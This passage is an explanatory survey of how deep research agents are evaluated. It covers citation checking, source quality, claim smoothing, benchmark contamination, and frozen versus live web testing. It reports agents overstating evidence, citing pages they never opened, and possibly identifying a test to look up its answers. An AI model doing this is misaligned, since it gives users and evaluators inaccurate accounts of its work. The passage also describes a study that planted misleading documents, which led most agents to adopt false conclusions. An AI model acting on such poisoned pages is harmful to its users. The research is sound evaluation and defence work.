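If a report gave an airport's passenger total for 2024 without a source, for example, the checker might look for the airport's annual statistics.

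Wang and colleagues generated 200 tasks from invented user profiles, filtered them, and kept the 100 that human experts rated highest. They collected reports on all 100 tasks from nine commercial systems between August and November 2025. The percentages below are shares of the statements the checker extracted.

| System | Statements per report | Right | Wrong | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 58 | 82% | 4% | 14% |
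| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87 | 77% | 5% | 19% |
| DeepSeek | 25 | 76% | 7% | 16% |
| OpenAI | 46 | 76% | 6% | 18% |
| Qwen3 | 37 | 72% | 9% | 17% |
| Doubao | 81 | 69% | 9% | 21% |
| Grok 4 | 47 | 62% | 12% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57 | 61% | 11% | 29% |
| Perplexity | 61 | 59% | 15% | 26% |

For every system, the checker found more statements it couldn't confirm than statements that were wrong. Wang and colleagues see weakly grounded claims as a bigger risk than outright errors. But some of the unconfirmed statements may be true and come from obscure or paywalled pages, so the score penalises an agent for finding something the checker can't.

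Four experts labelled 80 statements to test the checker. The checker agreed with them 73% of the time when "wrong" and "unknown" are counted as one category. One expert, assisted by GPT-5.2, then re-examined 20 disagreements and sided with the checker in 70% of them. If that expert was right, and the checker was also right whenever it agreed with the original labels, it was correct on roughly 92% of the statements.

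A claim can be true even if the cited source doesn't support it, as the vaccine example shows, so a tester needs to judge truth and support separately. *CompareDR* (2026) instructs the judge to do this, and to count a bad citation as bad even if other evidence supports the claim.

### Good sources, copies and old pages

Even a careful checker depends on the quality of what is online. In *Sources of Truth*, Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026) independently audited the free versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overview in June and July 2026. They repeatedly asked 20 mental health questions in English and recorded nearly 11,000 citations, 43.6% of which were to ten websites. Most of these sites were respectable, but a mistake on one could reach many users.

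Commercial health sites supplied 22.6% of the citations, the same share as government sites. On questions about medication, where sellers have the most to gain, the commercial share was 33.7%. These products answer quickly and search less than deep research agents do, so the figures may not apply to them.

*How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) cites an earlier test, DeepHalluBench, in which agents favoured evidence they found early or repeatedly. Repetition is useful evidence only when the sources are independent. Suppose two news sites each get a certain kind of figure wrong one time in ten. Both will be wrong about one time in a hundred if they check the figure separately, but one time in ten if one copies the other, so the copy adds no evidence. Five articles based on one press release are likewise one source, and an agent has to trace them back to the release to notice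 this.

Pages also go out of date, so a page can fully support a claim that is no longer true. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). According to The Express Tribune (2025), they found accuracy problems in 20% of the answers. ChatGPT, for instance, named Pope Francis as the current Pope after he had died.

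### Pages that mislead

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when an agent finds a convincing page that is wrong. For each of the 100 DeepResearch Bench tasks, they chose a false conclusion and had a model write documents supporting it. They added these documents to the material the agents could search, but not to the public web. They then counted how many final reports adopted the false conclusion, excluding those that only mentioned or rejected it.

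None of the reports adopted the false conclusion without a misleading document, but an average of 54.7% did with one, across two open systems that each ran on three models. Adding more misleading documents made little difference, and the average never rose above 61%. Agents were more likely to accept a document that looked like a research paper than one that looked like a social media post. They were also much more likely to accept one that arrived just before they wrote the report, when they had no more research to do.

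Google's deep research agent adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one document and 54% when given three. Zhu and colleagues had to supply those documents as local files, which an agent might reasonably trust more than a stranger's website.

The rate must be far lower in ordinary use, because most searches don't turn up a document written to support a particular falsehood. Still, *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) found that on many topics, including medical and financial ones, agents often rely on a surprisingly small set of pages that the public can edit.

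Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with web search, including the three that ran the agents, had all judged it misleading. A model that can recognise a false document when asked to check it may therefore still accept that document in the middle of a long task.

Reminding the agent to verify its evidence, checking the finished report, or doing both helped only partly. In one of the open systems, 60% to 76% of reports adopted the false conclusion without these defences, depending on the model, compared with 15% to 62% with both. For one model, both together worked slightly worse than either alone, perhaps because the final check searched the same contaminated material.

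### When honest sources disagree

A report can draw too strong a conclusion even when all its facts are true and all its citations are accurate. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call this "smoothing" in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. In one of their examples, an agent wrote that a method for training on data from separate institutions had "fundamentally" resolved the problem of uneven data, but the cited evidence showed only that the method helps.

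Smoothing is measured by first extracting a report's main conclusions. One agent searches all the cited documents for evidence that supports each conclusion, and another searches for exceptions and contrary results. A model judge compares the conclusion with both sets of evidence and scores it from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). A score of 3 or more means the conclusion materially overstates the evidence.

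On four collections of research questions, GPT-5.6 Sol overstated 25% to 27% of its conclusions, Claude Opus 5.5 45% to 54%, and Gemini Deep Research 85% to 93%. These rates are uncertain because a person who scored a sample without knowing which system wrote each conclusion agreed with only 62% of the judge's findings of material overstatement. The true rates could all be considerably lower, but this disagreement probably doesn't explain the gap between Sol and Gemini.

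One cause is that agents cite pages they haven't opened. On one of the collections, GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on search excerpts, which often leave out a study's limitations. Singha Roy and colleagues gave both models the full text of the pages they had cited and instructions to match each conclusion to its evidence. The share of overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Providing only the full text or only the instructions helped much less.

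*DeepTRACE*, an audit of commercial search and deep research products, also found that they often gave one-sided, confident answers to debated questions. The deep research modes were less overconfident than ordinary search.

### What checking costs the user

A user who can't rely on the citations has to check them. If it takes two minutes to open a source and find the relevant passage, checking all 87 statements in an average Gemini report from Wang and colleagues' test would take nearly three hours. This would show only whether the sources support the statements. To judge whether the agent weighed the evidence fairly, the user would also have to know the literature or read it.

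Russo, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Carnot* that an analyst who has to retrace the work by hand loses the benefit of automating it. Their system, also called Carnot, is meant to make retracing easier. It turns a question into a plan and shows each step as a cell in a notebook, a document that mixes text with runnable code. The user can correct the plan before it runs, inspect each step's inputs and outputs, and edit a step without rerunning earlier steps.

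In one example, an analyst asks for the main complaints in a set of product reviews. After running the first few steps, the analyst sees that the filter for complaints uses only the star ratings, not the written reviews. Correcting one cell fixes this. The mistake would have been almost impossible to notice in a finished summary.

Carnot works on data that users upload, so the documents are known in advance. On the open web, a notebook could show which pages the agent had read, but not an important page that its searches never returned. The user also has to spend time reading the steps and know enough to recognise a bad one.

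A simpler improvement is to store the supporting passage with each claim, as *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) recommends. If that cut each check from two minutes to 30 seconds, checking the 87 statements would take about 44 minutes.

Users can also check a sample of the agent's references. In *Semi-automated, evidence-based workflow for selection of reference chemicals*, toxicologists used deep research to gather evidence on a set of chemicals. For each chemical, they randomly picked at least two references on humans and two on animals. They confirmed that each reference existed, concerned the right chemical and matched the agent's summary.

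How much a sample reveals depends on the error rate. If a share *p* of the claims is faulty and the user checks *n* at random, then

P(at least one faulty claim in the sample) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Share of faulty claims | Chance that 4 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 59% | 14 |
| 10% | 34% | 29 |
| 5% | 19% | 59 |
| 1% | 4% | 299 |

Four checks per chemical would often miss even a high error rate for that chemical, although the combined checks are more likely to reveal a high error rate across the whole set. The formula assumes a very long report, so a short one needs somewhat fewer checks.

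Checking a sample of claims is a quick way to reject a bad report. At the failure rates Onweller and colleagues measured, 23% to 61%, a dozen checks would almost certainly turn up a problem. Approving a good report takes longer, since even 29 checks without a fault show only that the error rate is probably below 10%. They don't show which of the remaining claims are wrong.

A user can therefore check every claim that the decision depends on and a sample of the rest. For the 87-statement report, checking five such claims and 29 others would take 68 minutes at two minutes each. That is much less than the nearly three hours needed to check all 87, but it may still be longer than the agent took to write the report.

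## Testing on a web that changes and may contain the answers

Testers usually let deep research agents search the live web, because that is where people use them. The agents encounter the same outdated pages, blocked sites and copied errors as they would in ordinary use. But the web changes, so nobody can repeat such a test exactly, and an agent may find the test's answers online.

Suppose a tester asks the Falk question in March and again in October. In between, the newspaper may put the obituary behind a paywall, which makes the question harder, or a fan of old children's television may write a page about the composer who became a baker, which makes it much easier. Either change can affect the score even if the agent stays the same. The search engine may change too. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that search companies don't disclose how they rank pages and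 can change the method at any time.

Published test questions also spread as testers upload them to data-sharing sites such as Hugging Face, researchers quote them in papers, and students discuss them in forums. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that Hugging Face alone exposed 3% of the answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. When an agent finds such material during a test, it is called search-time contamination. This is often accidental, but a model may also identify a test and search for its answers.

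### Finding leaks in a trajectory

In June 2026, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured how often this happens on medical tests. They looked for three kinds of leak, each with its own method of detection:

1. **Metadata leak.** The search results include an address that seems connected with the test, such as a data-sharing site or a page with the test's name in its address. Software compares every address with a list of patterns.
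2. **Question leak.** The agent opens a page that contains the wording of the question but not the answer. Software finds the longest passage that the page and the question share, and divides its length by the length of the question.
3. **Answer leak.** The page has both the question and its answer. A model judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, looks for long verbatim passages from the question with the correct answer beside them.

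A medical guideline that helps the agent work out the answer doesn't count as an answer leak, and neither does a similar question about a different patient. The judge applied these rules fairly well. On 160 questions that people had also labelled, it found 83% of the answer leaks and raised no false alarms. On another test, about 95% of the leaks it reported were real.

The check for metadata leaks is much looser. Its patterns include the words "test" and "question", so an ordinary page about a blood test could trigger it.

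Most of the experiments used Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, because its full trajectories are visible. It answered 6,803 questions from six tests:

| Test | Questions | Questions with an answer leak | Score without search | Score with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 (2.7%) | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 42 (7.7%) | 92.0% | 94.9% |
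| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 (24.3%) | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 (0.9%) | 28.5% | 40.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, biology and chemistry | 149 | 3 (2.0%) | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 9 (3.0%) | 73.2% | 76.2% |

MedMCQA leaks most, probably because its questions come from Indian medical entrance exams, which many exam-preparation sites republish.

The agent clearly used what it found. In one run, it dropped its own line of reasoning as soon as it saw the answer on Chegg, a homework site. On MedMCQA, its provisional answer was right 19% of the time at the step where an answer leaked, and 79% of the time one step later. The 19% is too low because steps without a provisional answer counted as wrong, but the increase is still large. Some leaks misled the agent at first because the website listed the answer options in a different order, but the agent often corrected itself a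 step or two later.

Seeing the question without the answer did not reliably help. On MedMCQA, the agent got only 62% of those questions right, perhaps because it had searched longest on the hardest ones.

### How much the leaks raised scores

Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks inflate scores by up to 4%. That figure apparently comes from Humanity's Last Exam, where the agent scored 24.8% overall but 20.8% on the 77 questions without any kind of leak. The comparison is weak because those 77 questions may have been harder. The same calculation for MedMCQA would suggest that leaks lowered the score, since the agent scored 87.3% overall and 90.2% on the questions without a metadata leak. The detector also found only three answer leaks among the 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Even if the agent would have got all three wrong without the leaks, they added only two points to its score.

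MedMCQA has enough answer leaks for a rough estimate of how much they raised the agent's score. The agent got about 95% of the 507 affected questions right. Without the leaks, it might have scored 84% on them, its score on questions where search turned up only a suspicious web address, or 72%, its overall score without search. On those assumptions, the leaks added 2.5 to 5.5 points to its overall score. Search added 15 points in all, so most of that gain was probably legitimate, unless the affected questions were unusually hard.

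Three commercial agents answered the first 100 MedQA questions. Google's agent opened a page with both the question and the answer for 60 of them. It scored 97% without search, so these leaks could add little, and it scored 99% with search. Step Deep Research opened such pages for nine questions and scored 93% with search and 92% without.

The third agent, Valyu, had no leaks on MedQA, apparently because it searches selected professional sources. Wang and colleagues then gave it 100 questions from PubMedQA, a test based on abstracts in the medical database PubMed, which Valyu searches. It had leaks on 65 questions according to the paper's appendix, or 78% according to its main text. Restricting an agent to good sources therefore doesn't prevent leaks if the test came from those sources. It is debatable whether all of these were leaks, though, because someone with a research question ought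 to look for the study that answers it.

Wang and colleagues compared only runs with search and runs without it, so their experiments don't show how well blocking or filtering works. They recommend sealed collections of pages, visible trajectories and restricted access to test questions. Blocking Hugging Face alone would not be enough, since the answers also appeared on homework, flashcard and exam sites. However, wider blocking can shut agents out of useful sites such as GitHub, which hosts copies of test questions but also code and data that an agent may need for honest research.

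### Answers the model already knows

A model can also know an answer from training. Blocking websites doesn't prevent this, but testers can detect it by turning search off. This problem is separate from search-time contamination, which can affect a model that never saw the question in training and disappears when search is off.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) measured what six models could answer without any tools. On BrowseComp, the test of hidden facts, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions correctly at least once in four attempts, and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 20.4%. The models would score lower with a single attempt, but these are high figures for questions that people designed to require long searches.

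A model that has read widely may recognise the composer from two or three clues even if it has never seen the question, so removing copies of a test from the training data wouldn't solve the problem.

### Three remedies compared

Testers can freeze the web, grade answers against freshly fetched pages, or use questions that nobody has seen before. None of these solves every problem:

| Remedy | Leaked answers | Remembered answers | Repeating the test later | Testing commercial products |
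|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen pages | Absent, if testers screen the pages | Still help | Easy | Often impossible |
| Fresh sources | May turn up | Help less, since the agent must also cite a page | Only on a changed web | Possible |
| Private questions | Absent until the questions leak | Help if the facts are old | Only for the owner, on a changed web | Possible |
| Renewed questions | Rare at first | Help little at first | Loses its point as the questions age | Possible |

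#### Freezing the web

The research company FutureSearch built *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025), which is separate from the similarly named DeepResearch Bench, the test of written reports. It has 89 tasks, about 40% of them from the company's work for clients. One task is to find the total number of recalls of a certain class of medical device. For each task, FutureSearch stored web pages, typically between 10,000 and 111,000 depending on the kind of task.

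When an agent searches this frozen web, the software does the following:

1. It sends the query to Google.
2. It removes every result for which it has no stored copy.
3. It has a small model write new snippets from the stored pages.
4. It returns the list in Google's usual format, and the agent can open only the stored copies.

The order of the results still comes from the live search engine, so the frozen web isn't completely frozen.

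Bosse and colleagues ran 11 models on both versions, twice per task. Nine of them scored lower on the frozen web than on the live one, and the average score fell by about 0.03. OpenAI's o3 fell from 0.51 to 0.46 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning fell from 0.48 to 0.39, while Gemini 2.5 Pro barely changed. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores works out to about 0.92, so the ranking stayed mostly the same. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer agents may look for pages that were never stored.

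If a frozen copy of the web lacks the page with the answer, every agent fails, and if it lacks a misleading page, the task becomes too easy. Bosse and colleagues consider the second problem harder to prevent, because a tester can predict the path to the right answer but not all the paths to wrong ones. A frozen copy also has no blocked or broken pages, which users often encounter on the live web.

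The commercial products couldn't connect to the frozen web, so Bosse and colleagues tested them on the live web, and only on 66 of the tasks. The other tasks required blocking a page that already had the answer, which the products didn't allow.

BrowseComp-Plus is stricter, because its agents use a local search tool that never contacts the web. Chen and colleagues gave o3 the BrowseComp questions with their answers and asked it to find pages that supported each clue. Fourteen students spent more than 400 hours checking the pages, and also had to find any missing evidence. The team kept 830 of the 1,266 questions, then added distracting pages by splitting each question into about seven simpler searches and saving the results. The final collection has 100,195 documents.

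With everything local, testers can keep the same model and change only the search tool. GPT-5 scored 55.9% with BM25, a classic method that matches words, and 70.1% with a newer method that compares meanings and required fewer searches. With Google, it scored 59.9%.

The 70.1% is a poor guide to how GPT-5 would do on the web. The collection has a hundred thousand documents, far fewer than a search engine covers, and agents see only the first 512 tokens of each result. It also leaves out questions whose evidence o3 and the students couldn't find or whose pages the software couldn't download, and those questions may have been harder.

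Testers can also remove pages on purpose. *LiveBrowseComp* removed every document that supported an answer and left the distracting ones. Six models averaged 6.2% with this collection, compared with 26.1% without any search. The paper concludes that agents often use search to confirm a guess and struggle when they can't. Consistent with this, it also found that more than half of the agents' queries relied on information from their own reasoning rather than from a page. But an agent that drops a guess because it finds no evidence may be behaving well, even though its score falls.

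#### Grading against fresh sources

Perplexity's WANDR, from July 2026, grades answers against freshly fetched sources. It has 500 tasks and over 170,000 source-backed records, or about 340 per task.

If Melbourne raises its minimum grade in August, the university table's reference answer from June becomes wrong, and an agent that finds the new figure loses credit. A grader that opens the page the agent cited would accept the new figure. Remembered answers also help less with this method, since the agent has to supply a page that supports each one.

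However, a cited page may be wrong, or may change between the agent's visit and the grader's. Some websites also block automated graders, as researchers found when they checked links in reports. Fetching the cited pages establishes only precision. Measuring recall requires a list of expected records, which can still go out of date.

Perplexity's own system scores highest on the test. The result may still be right, but Perplexity chose the tasks and the grading rules and sells search, so a result from an independent team would be more convincing.

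#### Private and renewed questions

Bosse and colleagues published eight sample tasks and kept the rest private. This protects the answers, but it prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes. The tasks also become less private each time someone runs the test, because agents send parts of the questions to search companies.

The other option is to keep writing new questions. Java and colleagues' criteria for a good test include periodic updates and questions that no single web article answers. LiveBrowseComp, for example, has 335 questions that each depend on a fact less than 90 days old when the test was built, from sources such as earthquake records, sports results and notices of software flaws. It excludes famous events because developers may add those to a model within days. Reviewers also searched for older pages that would give the same information, and dropped any question that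 didn't need the recent fact.

Every one of the 11 models scored below 2% without search, so the questions did shut out memory. With search, their scores were far lower than on BrowseComp, as these examples show:

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp |
|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% |

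GLM 5.1 lost 34 points and DeepSeek V3.2 lost 14, which reversed their ranking. The new questions don't seem to be harder for people, who solved 31% of them and 30% of the BrowseComp questions. Memory therefore probably explains much of the drop. But recent, obscure pages may also be harder to find with the agents' search tool, and the human comparison doesn't rule that out.

Producing new questions takes a lot of work. Three people tried to solve each one, and the designers kept it only if nobody succeeded within 30 minutes. That check alone took about 500 hours for the 335 questions they kept, if everyone used the full half hour. The questions also quickly become less useful as a test, because agents could find them on Hugging Face and later models may have learned about the events in training. When testers replace the questions, they have to run the old models again to tell whether a higher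 score means a better agent or an easier set of questions.

### What simulated search shows

*DR Tulu 2* (2026), the paper on the small open model DR-Tulu2-4B, reports that agents that learned to search in a fixed collection did equally well on the live web. This is some evidence that such collections resemble the web. The paper's first author, Zijian Chen, also led BrowseComp-Plus, but worked on this paper with a different team at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and several universities.

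Chen and colleagues start with a set of documents and as few as 100 seeds, such as names or user queries. An agent explores the documents from each seed, then writes a question and a way to grade the answer. The software predicts what an agent would search for when trying to answer the question, and downloads those pages once. During training, the model searches only this local collection. The team built separate collections for general web questions, company filings and scientific papers.

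Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, published on 1 December, reports that one attempt at a task often takes more than 100 searches, and a full training run can take about 10 million. Using the local collections cut the average wait for search results during an attempt from 186 seconds to 0.8, and search fees from $4,548 to $17.52.

The team then tested the agents on the live web:

| Training | Accuracy on the live web |
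|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| On the live web | 35.4% |
| On local collections | 38.2% |

Local training did not lower scores in any of the three fields, though its 2.8-point lead may be due to chance. Earlier projects had reported a loss from local training, but they often used ready-made collections such as Wikipedia. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, adding pages that an agent was likely to look for worked better than using such a fixed collection.

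This shows that search skills learned on a well-chosen collection carry over to the web, but not that scores do. If questions were 20 points easier on the collection than on the web, agents could still learn good habits there, but their scores would be far too high. To test whether a collection can replace the web in evaluation, researchers have to run the same finished agents on both and compare the results, as Bosse and colleagues did.

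One training result suggests that training agents well and testing them accurately require different collections. The model searched more persistently and did better on the live web after training with a weaker search tool than with a stronger one. A weak tool may help in training because it forces an agent to keep trying, but in a test it would make a capable agent look worse than it is.

### What a score has to state

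DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 61.4% on BrowseComp in the *LiveBrowseComp* experiments and 67.4% in those of Wu and colleagues, without helpers in either case. Readers can't make sense of such a gap unless both teams describe the conditions. At a minimum, they need to know five things:

- **The date.** Pages change, and answers leak over time. Bosse and colleagues collected all their results within two months to keep the live and frozen webs similar. For renewed questions, readers also need the date of the questions, so that they can compare it with the model's training.
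- **The search engine.** It moved GPT-5's score by 14 points on BrowseComp-Plus. OpenRouter, for example, names the search provider beside its leading WideSearch score. The page reader belongs here too, since some agents see whole pages and others only excerpts.
- **The budget.** *LiveBrowseComp* allowed 256,000 tokens of context and 250 steps, and did not let agents condense their histories. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 a far larger budget on BrowseComp and did let it condense its history.
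- **The blocked sites.** "We blocked Hugging Face" and "we blocked every page with the question on it" describe very different tests. If the testers blocked nothing, they should say so and report how many trajectories contained an answer leak.
- **The number of runs.** Readers also need to know whether the score is an average or the best result. In *LiveBrowseComp*, the scores with search are averages of four runs, but the figures for answering BrowseComp from memory count a question as solved if any of four attempts was right. Extra runs can't make up for a small set of questions. With 335 questions, a score of 40% has a margin of error of about five points either way, so the top four models there, at 40.0% to 43.2%, are too close to rank.
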